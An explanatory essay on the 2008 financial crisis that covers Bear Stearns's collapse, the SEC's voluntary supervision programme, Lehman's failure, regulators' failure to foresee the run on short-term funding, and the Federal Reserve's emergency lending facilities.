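Investment banks helped companies sell new shares and bonds, traded securities and derivatives, and managed investors' money. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. The banks also acted as prime brokers for hedge funds, holding the funds' cash and securities, lending to them and settling their trades.

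Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five investment banks, with nearly $400 billion of assets, but the country's second-largest prime broker. Mortgages were the biggest part of its most profitable division, according to *March 2008*, a chapter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Bear owned mortgage lenders, turned their loans into securities and sold them. It aimed to sell mortgages rather than hold them, but in August 2007 it still had $13 billion of adjustable-rate mortgages waiting to be sold.

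The investment banks' equity paid for only a few per cent of what they held. They funded the rest with bonds, commercial paper, repo and cash that clients had left with them. The Yale Program on Financial Stability reports that Bear Stearns was borrowing $50 billion to $70 billion overnight in August 2007.

The parent companies were securities firms, so they had no insured deposits and could not use the discount window, the Federal Reserve's regular lending facility, which was open only to deposit-taking institutions. Their customers had other protections. The SEC's net capital rule required each broker-dealer, the subsidiary that dealt with customers, to keep enough liquid assets to pay its debts promptly. Other rules required it to keep customers' property separate from its own, and a compensation scheme covered some customer losses if it failed.

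According to SEC chairman Christopher Cox's *Testimony Concerning Recent Events in the Credit Markets* (2008), these protections worked at Bear, whose customers were never at risk of losing their cash or securities. But the protections gave the parent company's lenders no reason to keep lending.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

Before 2004 the SEC supervised the broker-dealers but not their parent companies or unregulated affiliates. A 2002 European Union directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to show that a home regulator supervised the whole group. A group that could not do so might face extra capital charges or have to set up a separate European holding company.

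In 2004 the SEC therefore created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. A parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group, and in return its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models that gave it more favourable treatment. The fullest account of the programme is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that Senator Charles Grassley requested after Bear's collapse.

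Each group had to keep capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank holding company well capitalised. The programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of total assets to equity, so a firm could meet the capital requirement while being highly leveraged. For example, a firm with $400 billion of assets and $12 billion of capital, all of it equity, has leverage of 33 to 1, about the same as Bear's. But if risk weights reduce the $400 billion to $90 billion, its capital ratio is 13.3%, above the 10% minimum. Bear's estimated ratio at the end of February 2008 was 13.5%.

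The SEC had about 13 people monitoring the firms, in teams of three per firm, and another seven inspecting them. After Bear collapsed, the agency asked Congress for money to increase the programme's staff from about 25 to 40. Cox also asked Congress to make the supervision mandatory and give the SEC explicit power to set capital and liquidity standards.

### Why the liquidity test missed the danger

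The programme also required each parent company to have enough cash to survive a year without new unsecured borrowing. The parent could not count cash held in its regulated subsidiaries, because regulators might refuse to release it in a crisis. Under 2006 agreements with Britain's Financial Services Authority, four of the firms also had to hold at least $10 billion in cash or easily sold securities, and Bear had to hold $5 billion. Bear put most of its reserve into uninsured money market funds because they paid more than bank deposits, according to the SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007).

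The test assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral. Suppose a firm has $18 billion in cash, $10 billion of unsecured debt due within a year and $80 billion of overnight repo. It passes with $8 billion to spare. But if lenders refuse to renew a quarter of the repo, the firm has to find $20 billion the next morning. It gets its securities back, but it could take three business days to turn them into cash. The firm runs out of money on the first day, even if it can sell the securities at full price.

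Cox told the Senate that no regulatory model, for commercial or investment banks, had allowed for a firm losing the ability to borrow against Treasury securities. This is a fair defence of the SEC's staff, but commercial banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve against good collateral if private lenders refused it. The finance professor Albert Kyle, whom the Inspector General hired as an expert, pointed out that assuming secured loans will remain available is reasonable only if a firm can count on borrowing from the Federal Reserve. The SEC had modelled its programme on bank supervision, but it could not give investment banks the access to Federal Reserve loans that commercial banks had.

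By late 2006, Bear was already using a 60-day analysis that allowed for secured lenders withdrawing, and it was trying to arrange loans that lenders could not withdraw at short notice. But during 2007 it also replaced much of its commercial paper with repo. This made the SEC's test easier to pass, since the test ignored repo withdrawals, but it left Bear more dependent on lenders who could withdraw their money overnight.

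### The Inspector General's findings

Bear had complied with the capital and liquidity requirements, so the SEC Office of Inspector General questioned whether the requirements were adequate. It also found that SEC staff had noticed many of Bear's weaknesses but had not made the firm correct them. Staff knew before Bear joined the programme that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and exceeded its own internal limits. They also knew that its mortgage risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked close to the traders they were supposed to check.

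The auditors found no record that the staff and Bear had discussed what would happen if mortgage securities became impossible to sell while the underlying mortgages were going bad. The SEC had admitted four of the five firms, including Bear, before finishing its inspections. It also reviewed Bear's 2006 annual report late, which delayed information about subprime mortgages that investors could have used.

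It is less clear whether the staff lacked power or were reluctant to use it. Michael Halloran, an adviser to Cox, told the FCIC that the SEC had ample authority to make Bear sell mortgage securities and reduce its leverage. He recalled asking Erik Sirri, who ran the programme, "Why can't we make them reduce risk?" and being told that the SEC's job was to protect customers' assets, not to tell the firms how to run their businesses. Kyle found no sign that staff had pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. They behaved as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio was above 10%.

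However, the programme's stated mission included responding to weaknesses that might endanger the wider financial system. SEC managers accepted 21 of the audit's 26 recommendations. The auditors did not try to determine what caused Bear's collapse, so their criticisms do not show that better supervision would have saved the firm.

### How money leaves a dealer bank

*The Failure Mechanics of Dealer Banks* (Duffie, 2010) describes the "new forms of bank runs" that dealer banks suffered in the crisis. These banks trade securities and derivatives with clients and with one another. The paper's example is an imaginary Alpha Bank that has just lost a lot of money on its trades. Its short-term lenders, hedge-fund clients and derivatives counterparties can each take cash out in a different way. The bank also depends on a clearing bank to process its payments.

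Repo lenders withdraw funding by declining to renew their loans, and hedge funds do so by moving their cash and securities to another prime broker. The hedge funds' withdrawals hurt the dealer because it may be using one client's cash to finance loans to another. At Bear, departing clients' cash also sat in separate accounts and could take two days to release, so Bear had to pay them with its own money first. On the night of 13 March, clients could still withdraw $12 billion of cash. According to an FCIC interview summary (2010), Bear's finance chief, Samuel Molinaro, said hedge funds were leaving every investment bank for commercial banks, which they regarded as safe havens.

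A weakened bank's derivatives counterparty can demand more collateral or ask another dealer to take over its side of the contract. That dealer would then depend on the bank for payment, so it may refuse. Others in the market see a refusal as a sign that a well-informed firm is worried.

The clearing bank has the most power over a dealer because it finances the dealer during the day. JPMorgan Chase, as Bear's clearing bank, was its main daytime repo lender, but had no obligation to lend if it thought Bear might fail before the evening. A dealer that loses its clearing bank cannot settle its trades, even if its securities are good.

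Duffie's *How Big Banks Fail and What to Do About It* explains that a weakened dealer may also have to use up its remaining liquid capital to look strong. Refusing a client's request or delaying a payment would confirm rumours that it is in trouble.

### Bear Stearns's last week

Two of Bear's hedge funds failed in the summer of 2007. As a result, Bear took nearly $1.6 billion of subprime assets onto its books, and in November it wrote down its mortgage assets by $1.9 billion, according to passages of the FCIC's report that Crane Data reproduced. The fund manager Federated had stopped buying Bear's unsecured commercial paper in October, though it kept lending to Bear through repo. State Street's fund management business would lend to Bear only overnight.

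The SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008) includes daily figures for the cash and easily sold assets that Bear's parent company held.

| Date in 2008 | Liquidity pool ($ billion) | Adjusted for the customer protection rule ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 8.4 | – |
| 22 February | 15.0 | – |
| 6 March | 21.0 | – |
| 7 March | 18.0 | – |
| 10 March | 18.1 | 15.1 |
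| 11 March | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| 12 March | 12.4 | – |
| 13 March | 2.0 | – |

On Monday 10 March, Moody's downgraded some mortgage securities that a Bear Stearns trust had issued. Shortened headlines reported that Moody's had downgraded Bear Stearns itself. This had much the same effect as the false newspaper report in Diamond's example. Bear's repo lenders all renewed their loans that day, but SEC officials doubted that this would last.

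On Tuesday the Federal Reserve announced it would lend Treasuries to investment banks against mortgage securities, starting more than two weeks later. Many investors assumed the announcement was meant for Bear and worried that the help would come too late. The same day Hayman Capital, a hedge fund, tried to transfer to Bear a small derivatives contract it had with Goldman Sachs. Goldman replied, "GS does not consent to this trade." Goldman consented the next morning, but by then other firms had heard about the refusal.

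Bear's chief executive, Alan Schwartz, went on television to deny the rumours. On Wednesday derivatives counterparties demanded more collateral, and that evening Fidelity and Mellon said they might hesitate to renew some of their repo loans. On Thursday some lenders refused to lend to Bear even against Treasuries. The board heard that Bear might have to pay out $12 billion to $15 billion over two days and had only $2.8 billion of unsecured credit lines. Bear told the SEC that it could not operate normally on Friday.

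Most of the cash left on Thursday, when the reported pool fell by more than $10 billion. The pool had also fallen by $6.6 billion on Tuesday, but after adjustment for cash set aside for customers, it was slightly higher than on Monday. Even daily reports gave the SEC little time to act.

On Friday morning the New York Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan. The loan frightened investors, and State Street refused to lend overnight even after the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, called its managers. Bear's shares, which had peaked at $168 a year earlier, closed below $30. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm for $2 a share, later raised to $10, with financing from the Federal Reserve.

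### Lehman Brothers

Bear had high leverage, large overnight debts and mortgage assets that were hard to sell. The other investment banks shared these weaknesses to varying degrees. Officials worried most about Lehman because of its property investments and its dependence on commercial paper and repo. Lehman had one advantage over Bear because the Federal Reserve had begun lending to investment banks against collateral in March.

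On 10 September 2008 Lehman announced that it expected a quarterly loss of $3.9 billion. Some of its tri-party repo lenders had already left, and withdrawals continued for the rest of the week. Over the weekend officials tried to find a buyer, but Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead, and talks with the British bank Barclays failed. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September because it did not have enough cash to open that morning.

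The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, later told the FCIC that a loan would not have saved Lehman. He thought lenders would have taken the money and left, and taxpayers would have borne the losses.

On 21 September the Federal Reserve agreed to let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies under its supervision. That left the SEC's programme with no firms to supervise, and the agency closed it before the end of the month.

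### Did the 2004 rule let leverage soar?

A popular explanation for these failures is that the SEC removed a limit on the firms' borrowing when it created the programme. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2008 that the firms' debt soared after the SEC exempted them. RealClearMarkets' *The SEC Killed Wall Street On April 28, 2004* (2009) drew on Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who had helped write the old rule. According to this article, leverage had generally stayed around 12 to 1, below a ceiling of 15 to 1, until the SEC abolished the ceiling. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder repeated the claim.

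This account misdescribes the old rule. The rule applied to the broker-dealer subsidiaries, whereas the 33-to-1 figure usually quoted for Bear describes the whole group. A broker-dealer could either keep its debt below 15 times its net capital or hold net capital of at least 2% of certain amounts that customers owed it, subject to a small minimum. Under the second test, the 15-to-1 limit did not apply, and $1 of capital could support $50 of those customer debts. RealClearMarkets' *The Foul Deed of the SEC in 2004* (2011) cites a government study and a speech by Sirri as evidence that the SEC did not materially change the capital requirements. It instead blames the agency for letting firms build up so much secured borrowing.

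Investment banks were as highly leveraged in 1997 and 1998 as they were just before the crisis, according to Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012). They did not need the 2004 rule to reach that level, so the history of leverage does not fit the popular explanation well either.

The SEC's 2004 rule kept the permitted leverage ratio the same but let broker-dealers measure their capital using their own models, which may have let some of them operate with less capital. The economist Andrew Lo argued that the SEC had not undone any leverage restrictions, and The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) replied that this was true "only in a very narrow sense". The better criticism is that the SEC gained oversight of the parent companies in 2004 and did not limit their leverage, although bank regulators already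 had such a limit for banks.

### Illiquid or insolvent?

Cox argued that Bear failed through "a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". In his favour, its reported capital was well above the minimum, and it had $21 billion of liquid assets a week before it ran out of cash. Some lenders also refused to accept even Treasuries as collateral, though a lender worried only about the value of mortgage securities would still have taken them.

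The opposing view is that Bear's assets were worth less than its accounts showed, and that its lenders ran because they suspected this. Pickard, for example, blamed inadequate capital and too few limits on debt. Bear calculated its capital ratio using its own valuations of mortgage securities that hardly anyone was trading. At leverage of 33 to 1, a fall of about 3% in its assets' value would have wiped out its equity. Its usual leverage was probably higher than its published figures suggested, because it sold assets at the end of each quarter and bought them back soon afterwards.

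Bond investors also had doubts about Bear. It had recently issued a ten-year bond that paid 3.62 percentage points more than Treasuries, but by March 2008 investors wanted 4.60 points more than Treasuries. The Inspector General concluded that Bear had turned to secured borrowing partly because lenders did not think it had enough capital to justify lending without collateral.

The terms of the sale do not settle the question. The price of $2 a share may not reflect what Bear was worth, because its board's minutes record that the government would not allow a higher price, as it did not want to rescue shareholders. JPMorgan also wanted the Federal Reserve's help with $30 billion of Bear's riskier assets, and took only the first $1.2 billion of any losses on them. This suggests that JPMorgan, which had unusually good information, was worried about their value, although any buyer with one weekend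 to examine them would have wanted protection.

The two explanations are compatible. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, told the FCIC that Bear had both a liquidity problem and a capital problem. Money and Banking's *Liquidity Runs* describes how lenders who lose confidence in a firm's solvency can start a run that is nearly impossible to reverse. An overnight lender earns little extra by staying and may face months of trouble if the firm fails, so even a small chance of insolvency is a good reason to leave.

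Mortgage losses and high leverage probably made Bear vulnerable, and it failed within a week because it relied on overnight borrowing. The case for insolvency is stronger for Lehman, because it lost its lenders even though it could already borrow from the Federal Reserve against collateral. That doesn't prove Lehman was insolvent, since a solvent firm can also run out of acceptable collateral.

An illiquid firm needs a loan, while an insolvent one needs new capital or an orderly closure. The SEC could not lend to the firms it supervised. Cox also told the Senate that the FDIC could by law take over and wind up a failing insured bank, but that Congress had created nothing similar for investment banks.

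## What regulators saw before the run and why they did not prepare for it

Federal officials knew about every kind of borrowing that failed in 2007 and 2008. Bank regulators had written capital rules for conduits, the SEC oversaw money market funds and investment banks, and the Federal Reserve traded repo with large dealers. A few economists had warned that the newer parts of finance could cause a general crisis. But officials did not expect short-term lenders to abandon these markets one after another, or think that losses on subprime mortgages could make them do so.

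### Earlier runs outside the banks

Lenders other than depositors had run before. In June 1970 the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt with commercial paper outstanding. Investors became reluctant to renew other companies' paper, so the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to borrow from it and lend to those companies. In 1994 a small money market fund broke the buck, meaning its shares fell below $1. Neither episode became a wider panic, partly because banks or fund managers supplied the missing money.

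The closest precedent came in 1998, when the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund. LTCM had borrowed heavily to bet that small differences between prices would close, but they widened after Russia's debt crisis. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) reports that the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Federal Reserve's interest rates, heard that September that repo lenders held $125 billion of the fund's assets and that the fund had another $1.45 trillion of positions off its balance sheet. More than fifteen institutions had very large exposures to it. One governor complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did.

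The committee then largely forgot about LTCM. After one more conference call, members mentioned LTCM only twice, in passing, between 1999 and 2006. It appeared in 12 of the 14,253 documents that the Federal Reserve published between 1998 and 2008.

### Rajan's warning and the Federal Reserve's reply

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium. Rajan (2005) argued that investment managers gained more from high returns than they lost from low ones, which gave them reason to take "tail risks" that pay well in most years and very occasionally cause enormous losses. Managers also had reason to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks no worse than the rest, so many of them could end up holding the same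 hidden risk.

In earlier crises banks had supplied cash to those who needed it. Rajan doubted they could always do so again, because they now relied on trading in the markets to hedge the complicated products they had created and the guarantees they had given. A crisis could raise doubts about the banks themselves just when others needed their help. Something close to this happened two years later to the banks behind commercial paper conduits.

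Rajan thought financial change had made the world much better off and that the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" had grown but was still small. He suggested that regulators might have to look beyond commercial and investment banks, and that managers might keep some of their own wealth in the assets they managed. He was more concerned with managers' incentives than with any one market, and he called for more research on how large the danger was.

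Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, argued the opposing view in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He set out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman until early 2006. It held that new financial products spread risk to those willing to bear it, and that private firms are generally quite effective at protecting themselves. It also held that government regulation can weaken this self-protection, so it should be narrow and clearly better than what firms would do on their own. Kohn accepted that individual investors might be taking more risk, but denied that this necessarily endangered the whole system.

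Kohn pointed out that credit had kept flowing between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices fell sharply and defaults rose. But shareholders cannot demand their money back from a company as overnight lenders can from a dealer, so those years tested the system's ability to absorb losses more than its ability to meet withdrawals. Kohn also thought that central banks could cushion a market crisis like that of 1998 more easily than a crisis at banks, and the near-failure of LTCM that year had left him more confident about market-based finance.

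Kohn expected employers to restrain their fund managers because they had reputations to protect. This was partly true of money market funds, but the Reserve Primary Fund still bought Lehman's debt.

### Doubts inside the Federal Reserve

Some officials shared part of Rajan's concern. In May 2005 Greenspan warned in a speech that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses for the firms that traded with it. The next month the FOMC discussed housing at length. One staff economist estimated that houses might be overpriced by as much as 20%, while William Poole, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, suggested that they might be too cheap.

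Lenders were selling risky mortgages into securities, so supervisors could hardly criticise a bank for loans it no longer held. Governor Susan Bies asked the question that mattered most for shadow banking: "Where does the market discipline kick in?" Another governor, Mark Olson, thought investors in mortgage securities might be the last to recognise the risk. Yet Bies ended the two-day meeting saying she was not overly concerned, because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

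In December 2006 she warned again that many private mortgage securities were riskier than investors realised. Ben Bernanke, by then chairman, summed up the committee's view that the economy was divided, and that housing might do badly but made up only about 15% of activity.

Golub and colleagues also counted how often FOMC members used certain terms between 2003 and 2007. Inflation-related terms usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, but members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages or the new credit derivatives before 2007. A large difference is unsurprising, since the FOMC exists mainly to set interest rates. But the Federal Reserve was also responsible for financial stability, and these were the meetings where its leaders discussed the economy together.

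### What the Federal Reserve expected in 2007

On 28 March 2007 Bernanke told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the effect of subprime problems on the economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained", as quoted in Central Banking's *Fed's Bernanke on the economic outlook*. The Washington Times (2007) reported from the same hearing that he considered inflation the greater risk. Investors were not alarmed either and kept buying conduits' paper until the end of July.

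The FOMC met again on 7 August, the day after American Home Mortgage filed for bankruptcy. According to The New York Times, Bernanke wondered aloud why roughly $100 billion of subprime losses had led to trillions of dollars of losses in financial markets. The run on commercial paper partly explains the larger losses.

The Federal Open Market Committee soon heard an explanation of the run. On 10 August 2007 Bernanke opened a conference call by mentioning difficulties with commercial paper funding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call*. On 18 September William Dudley, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, described how investors had lost confidence in complicated securities, causing asset-backed commercial paper to shrink rapidly. He spoke six months before Bear Stearns collapsed and a year before Lehman did. The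 failure to anticipate a run therefore explains why regulators were unprepared in August 2007 much better than it explains why they were unprepared in September 2008.

### What the transcripts show

In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) asked why the FOMC was so slow to recognise the crisis. According to an earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they applied topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups words which tend to occur together, to transcripts of the committee's meetings from 2000 to 2008. They used it to estimate which subjects dominated and whether members discussed them together, then read the transcripts closely.

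Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment, dominated the discussions throughout. Members talked about house prices, subprime loans and mortgage securities separately and never connected them to explain how foreclosures could threaten the financial system. They also tended to interpret worrying facts favourably or treat them as normal. Even after Lehman's bankruptcy, they showed little sign of recognising that a serious economic collapse was under way.

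Fligstein and colleagues conclude that macroeconomic theory made these connections hard to see. The evidence that members did not make the connections is stronger than the evidence for why. A committee that sets interest rates would talk mostly about macroeconomics whatever its members believed, so the topic model cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of their task. The transcripts also don't record what bank examiners said elsewhere in the Federal Reserve. But Golub and colleagues, using different methods, also found that members raised relevant concerns and then let them drop.

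### Competing explanations

One explanation is that officials still expected crises to start in banks. Bies found the banks' capital reassuring, and Kohn compared the new markets favourably with "old-style crises" at deposit-taking institutions. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, regulators believed that moving risk into shadow banking made the core of the system safer. The Federal Reserve also used forecasting models based on the assumption that financial markets would keep working smoothly, according to Truthdig's *Records Show Federal Reserve Wildly Misunderstood Crisis*. The SEC similarly expected lenders to keep accepting good collateral.

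The bank agencies are an important exception to this explanation. In 2004 they wrote that a bank might have to buy its conduit's assets at the first sign of trouble. They had imagined a run on a conduit, but the low capital charge they set made sense only if few banks would have to honour their guarantees at once.

Missing data mattered most in repo. Nobody had a full record of bilateral loans, and as early as 1998 a Federal Reserve official asked how LTCM had borrowed so much without anyone noticing. But figures on asset-backed commercial paper existed, and the Federal Reserve had about 2,500 supervisory staff and 500 economists. According to an article quoted by Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, bad data cannot explain why the Federal Reserve discounted the good data it had.

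Responsibility was also divided. The Federal Reserve supervised bank holding companies, the SEC supervised investment banks and money market funds, and many mortgage lenders were regulated mainly by the states. Barth, Caprio and Levine, in *Misdiagnosis incomplete cures of financial regulatory failures*, doubt that this division was a primary cause, since regulators could telephone one another and already had a joint council for examining financial institutions. That council did not include the SEC, which weakens the argument. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets included both the SEC and the Federal Reserve, but in 1999 it recommended exempting custom-made derivatives from federal regulation, so bringing the agencies together did not guarantee more caution.

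Officials' own statements show that they relied on market discipline. Greenspan told Congress in 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. Golub and colleagues think "free-market ideology" is too simple a description, because Greenspan accepted that bubbles happen and that firms misjudge risk. They think the Federal Reserve worked from three linked beliefs: that it should concentrate on inflation, that managers' self-interest would usually prevent dangerous risks from building up, and that it could deal with a bubble after it burst. The mild recession of 2001 seemed to confirm the third belief.

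Industry pressure is harder to assess. Golub and colleagues found no evidence that financial firms had captured the Federal Reserve, so that it served them instead of the public. But they relied on official documents, which are unlikely to record improper influence. Even without corruption, regulators may come to think like the people they deal with every day. The 2004 capital rule is a more visible case. The agencies halved their proposed charge after the industry objected, although they also gave reasons of their own.

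Missing data and divided powers limited what any one agency could do, but they do not explain why the FOMC dropped the subject of LTCM after discussing it at length, or why Bies's warnings led to no action. The belief that markets would control most risks, and that the Federal Reserve could deal with the rest afterwards, explains those failures better. Organisational routine probably reinforced this belief. Meetings every six or seven weeks returned to growth and inflation, and policymakers had no regular occasion to revisit an old warning about repo.

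### The Inquiry Commission and its dissenters

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable. It found widespread failures of regulation and corporate governance, too much borrowing and risk-taking, and ill-prepared policymakers. KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis Report Concludes* (2011) reported that the commission also criticised firms' dependence on short-term funding. The six members appointed by Democrats supported the report, and the four appointed by Republicans dissented.

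Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, named ten essential causes of the crisis. Their list, published by the Hoover Institution, includes the housing bubble, the banks' large bets on it, and the panic itself. RTTNews quotes them rejecting "as too simplistic" the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis. CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reports their argument that more regulation might not have prevented a global crisis.

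The global spread of the crisis is a good objection to explanations based only on American policy, but a weaker one to explanations based on regulation, because most European regulators were also lenient towards conduits.

The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, put much of the blame on government housing policy. In his *Dissenting Statement*, he called the majority's report a "just so story" that did not explain how practices that had gone on for years suddenly caused a worldwide crisis. Runs are one possible explanation, because a firm can renew overnight loans for years and then lose them in a week. A practice can therefore be dangerous long before it causes visible harm. Wallison's own explanation has the same problem if housing policy had also encouraged risky loans for years.

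The commission's critics have a stronger case when they dispute that deregulation was the main cause. Mahoney (2018), in *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis*, examined the two laws most often blamed and rejected the claim. The 1999 law ended the limits on affiliation between banks and securities firms, and the 2000 law kept custom-made derivatives largely unregulated. Bear Stearns and Lehman were independent investment banks, so they did not need the 1999 law to exist or to borrow overnight. But an argument that repealing old rules did not cause the crisis does not refute the argument that failing to extend protections to new kinds of borrowing did.

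### Is the shadow-banking account a myth?

*Systemic Risk Regulation and the Myths of the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Michel 2022), from the Cato Institute, argues that regulated commercial banks did most of the risky business and that federal regulators approved it. This is the most direct challenge to the usual account, in which unregulated firms took risks out of regulators' sight.

| Activity | Commercial banks' share, according to Michel |
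|---|---|
| Main functions of securitisation, 1990–2008 | Well over 90% |
| Asset-backed commercial paper, by sponsor, 2007 | 74% ($911 billion) |
| Institutional prime money market funds, by sponsor, end of 2007 | 52% ($612 billion) |

Michel also blames regulation for steering banks into assets that later lost value. A 2001 rule gave highly rated private securities the same low risk weight as those issued by government-backed agencies, and the ten largest banks bought more of the private securities. Fein's *The Shadow Banking Charade* (2013) likewise traces how traditional banks themselves became shadow banks. A later blog post by mindthegap1776, *The Real Threat Isn't Private Credit*, goes further and says that banking regulators "knew exactly what was going on".

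Michel is largely right about conduits, since banks sponsored most of them with their supervisors' knowledge. But the shares in the table measure different things. The first covers who issued, underwrote and serviced the securities, not who supplied the money to hold them. The third counts funds that banks managed, which Michel treats as having explicit bank guarantees, though they generally did not. Bear Stearns, Lehman and the manager of the Reserve Primary Fund were not commercial banks.

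He also doubts that panic spread from one money market fund to another. Institutional investors made 95% of the net redemptions from prime funds, they tended to leave funds with weaker sponsors, and many prime funds gained assets. This is good evidence that investors did not withdraw indiscriminately. But a run can be selective, because investors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to leave the weakest fund first. And in the first weeks of the 2007 run, even commercial paper programmes that looked sound were at greater risk.

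Michel concludes that applying bank-like rules more widely would be misguided, because heavy regulation had not made banks stable. The evidence on conduits suggests a narrower lesson, that regulators can leave gaps in the rules for firms they already oversee as well as leaving other firms outside the rules. Banks were regulated, but they had to hold far less capital against assets they guaranteed than against assets they owned.

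### Foresight, authority and will

*Lending Blind* (Levy Economics Institute, 2015) concludes from the 2008 transcripts that the FOMC did not understand how closely the fate of regulated banks had become tied to shadow banking. This is compatible with Michel's evidence that supervisors had approved the connections one at a time, because regulators can know that a market exists without understanding how it might fail.

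Officials who saw a danger did not always have the power to act. In March 2007 Bernanke said that the Federal Reserve could write rules for all mortgage lenders but could not enforce them against most nonbank lenders, according to The Washington Times (2007). He was also wary of strict rules because he worried they would make it harder for people to buy homes. The SEC could not lend to Bear Stearns, but it could have pressed the firm to borrow less.

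The bank agencies had the least excuse for not preparing for a run on conduits, because they could see the guarantees and had the authority to require more capital in 2004. The New York Times reported that during 2007 the Federal Reserve also approved acquisitions by some of the banks most exposed to subprime mortgages, including Citigroup and Bank of America.

Officials could have prepared for a run without predicting its date or cause. They could have worked out who would lend to a large dealer that lost its repo funding, and what would happen to a money market fund whose sponsor could not pay. The Levy Economics Institute found that the FOMC had not considered the implications of a serious crisis in advance, and so had to make policy during one.

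## Emergency loans and guarantees in 2008

Officials had no plan for a run on dealers or money market funds, but they had several old laws with broad wording. Between December 2007 and October 2008 they used these laws, and one new one, to give borrowers other than banks something like the loans and insurance that banks had had since the 1930s. Most of the figures come from two reports to Congress: *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the government's rescue spending.

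| Measure | Who it helped | Announced | Legal basis | Peak size or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | Banks | 12 December 2007 | Federal Reserve Act, section 10B | $493 billion |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Dealers | 11 March 2008 | Federal Reserve Act, sections 14 and 13(3) | $236 billion |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Dealers | 16 March 2008 | Section 13(3) | $130 billion |
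| Treasury guarantee | Money market fund investors | 19 September 2008 | Gold Reserve Act of 1934 | $3.2 trillion |
| Asset-backed paper facility (AMLF) | Money market funds, through banks | 19 September 2008 | Section 13(3) | $152 billion |
| Higher deposit insurance limit | Bank depositors | October 2008 | New act of Congress | $250,000 an account |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies and conduits that sold paper | 7 October 2008 | Section 13(3) | $348 billion |
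| Debt Guarantee Program | Banks and their parent companies | 14 October 2008 | Federal Deposit Insurance Act | More than $600 billion over its life |

### Loans to banks

The Federal Reserve began by trying to help the institutions it already served. In August 2007 it cut the interest rate at its discount window by half a percentage point and extended the loans from overnight to as much as 30 days. Banks borrowed only slightly more than before, because a bank that used the window risked looking desperate if its other lenders found out. Borrowers from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had faced the same risk in 1932.

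The Term Auction Facility reduced this problem by auctioning one- or three-month loans to many banks at once. Bidders usually set the interest rate, and they waited three days for the money, so a bid did not suggest that a bank needed cash immediately.

Foreign banks were also short of dollars, because they owned dollar assets but had few dollar deposits. Money market funds were their largest source of dollars, as Baba, McCauley and Ramaswamy explain in *US dollar money market funds and non-US banks*. The Federal Reserve therefore swapped dollars for foreign currency with 14 central banks, which lent the dollars to banks in their own countries. The swaps peaked at $586 billion.

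### Section 13(3) and the dealers

None of these loans could go to an American investment bank. To lend to one, the Federal Reserve needed section 13(3), the 1932 clause on lending to individuals, partnerships and corporations. By 2008 the clause let the Board authorise such loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The borrower did not have to be under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but it had to show that it could not get adequate credit from banks and offer security that satisfied the Reserve Bank making the loan.

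The Board first used the clause in this crisis for the Term Securities Lending Facility, which lent Treasury securities to dealers for 28 days. A dealer whose repo lenders had refused its mortgage securities could pledge them to the Federal Reserve, receive Treasuries and borrow against those instead. The Federal Reserve already lent Treasuries to dealers under section 14 of its founding act, but the Board decided that that section did not let it accept private mortgage securities as collateral.

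The first auction was on 27 March, too late for Bear Stearns. The loan that kept Bear open over its last weekend also relied on section 13(3), although the money went through JPMorgan's bank. The Board could have lent to Bear directly, but on Thursday night lawyers had prepared documents only for the indirect loan. Bear repaid it on Monday with almost $4 million in interest.

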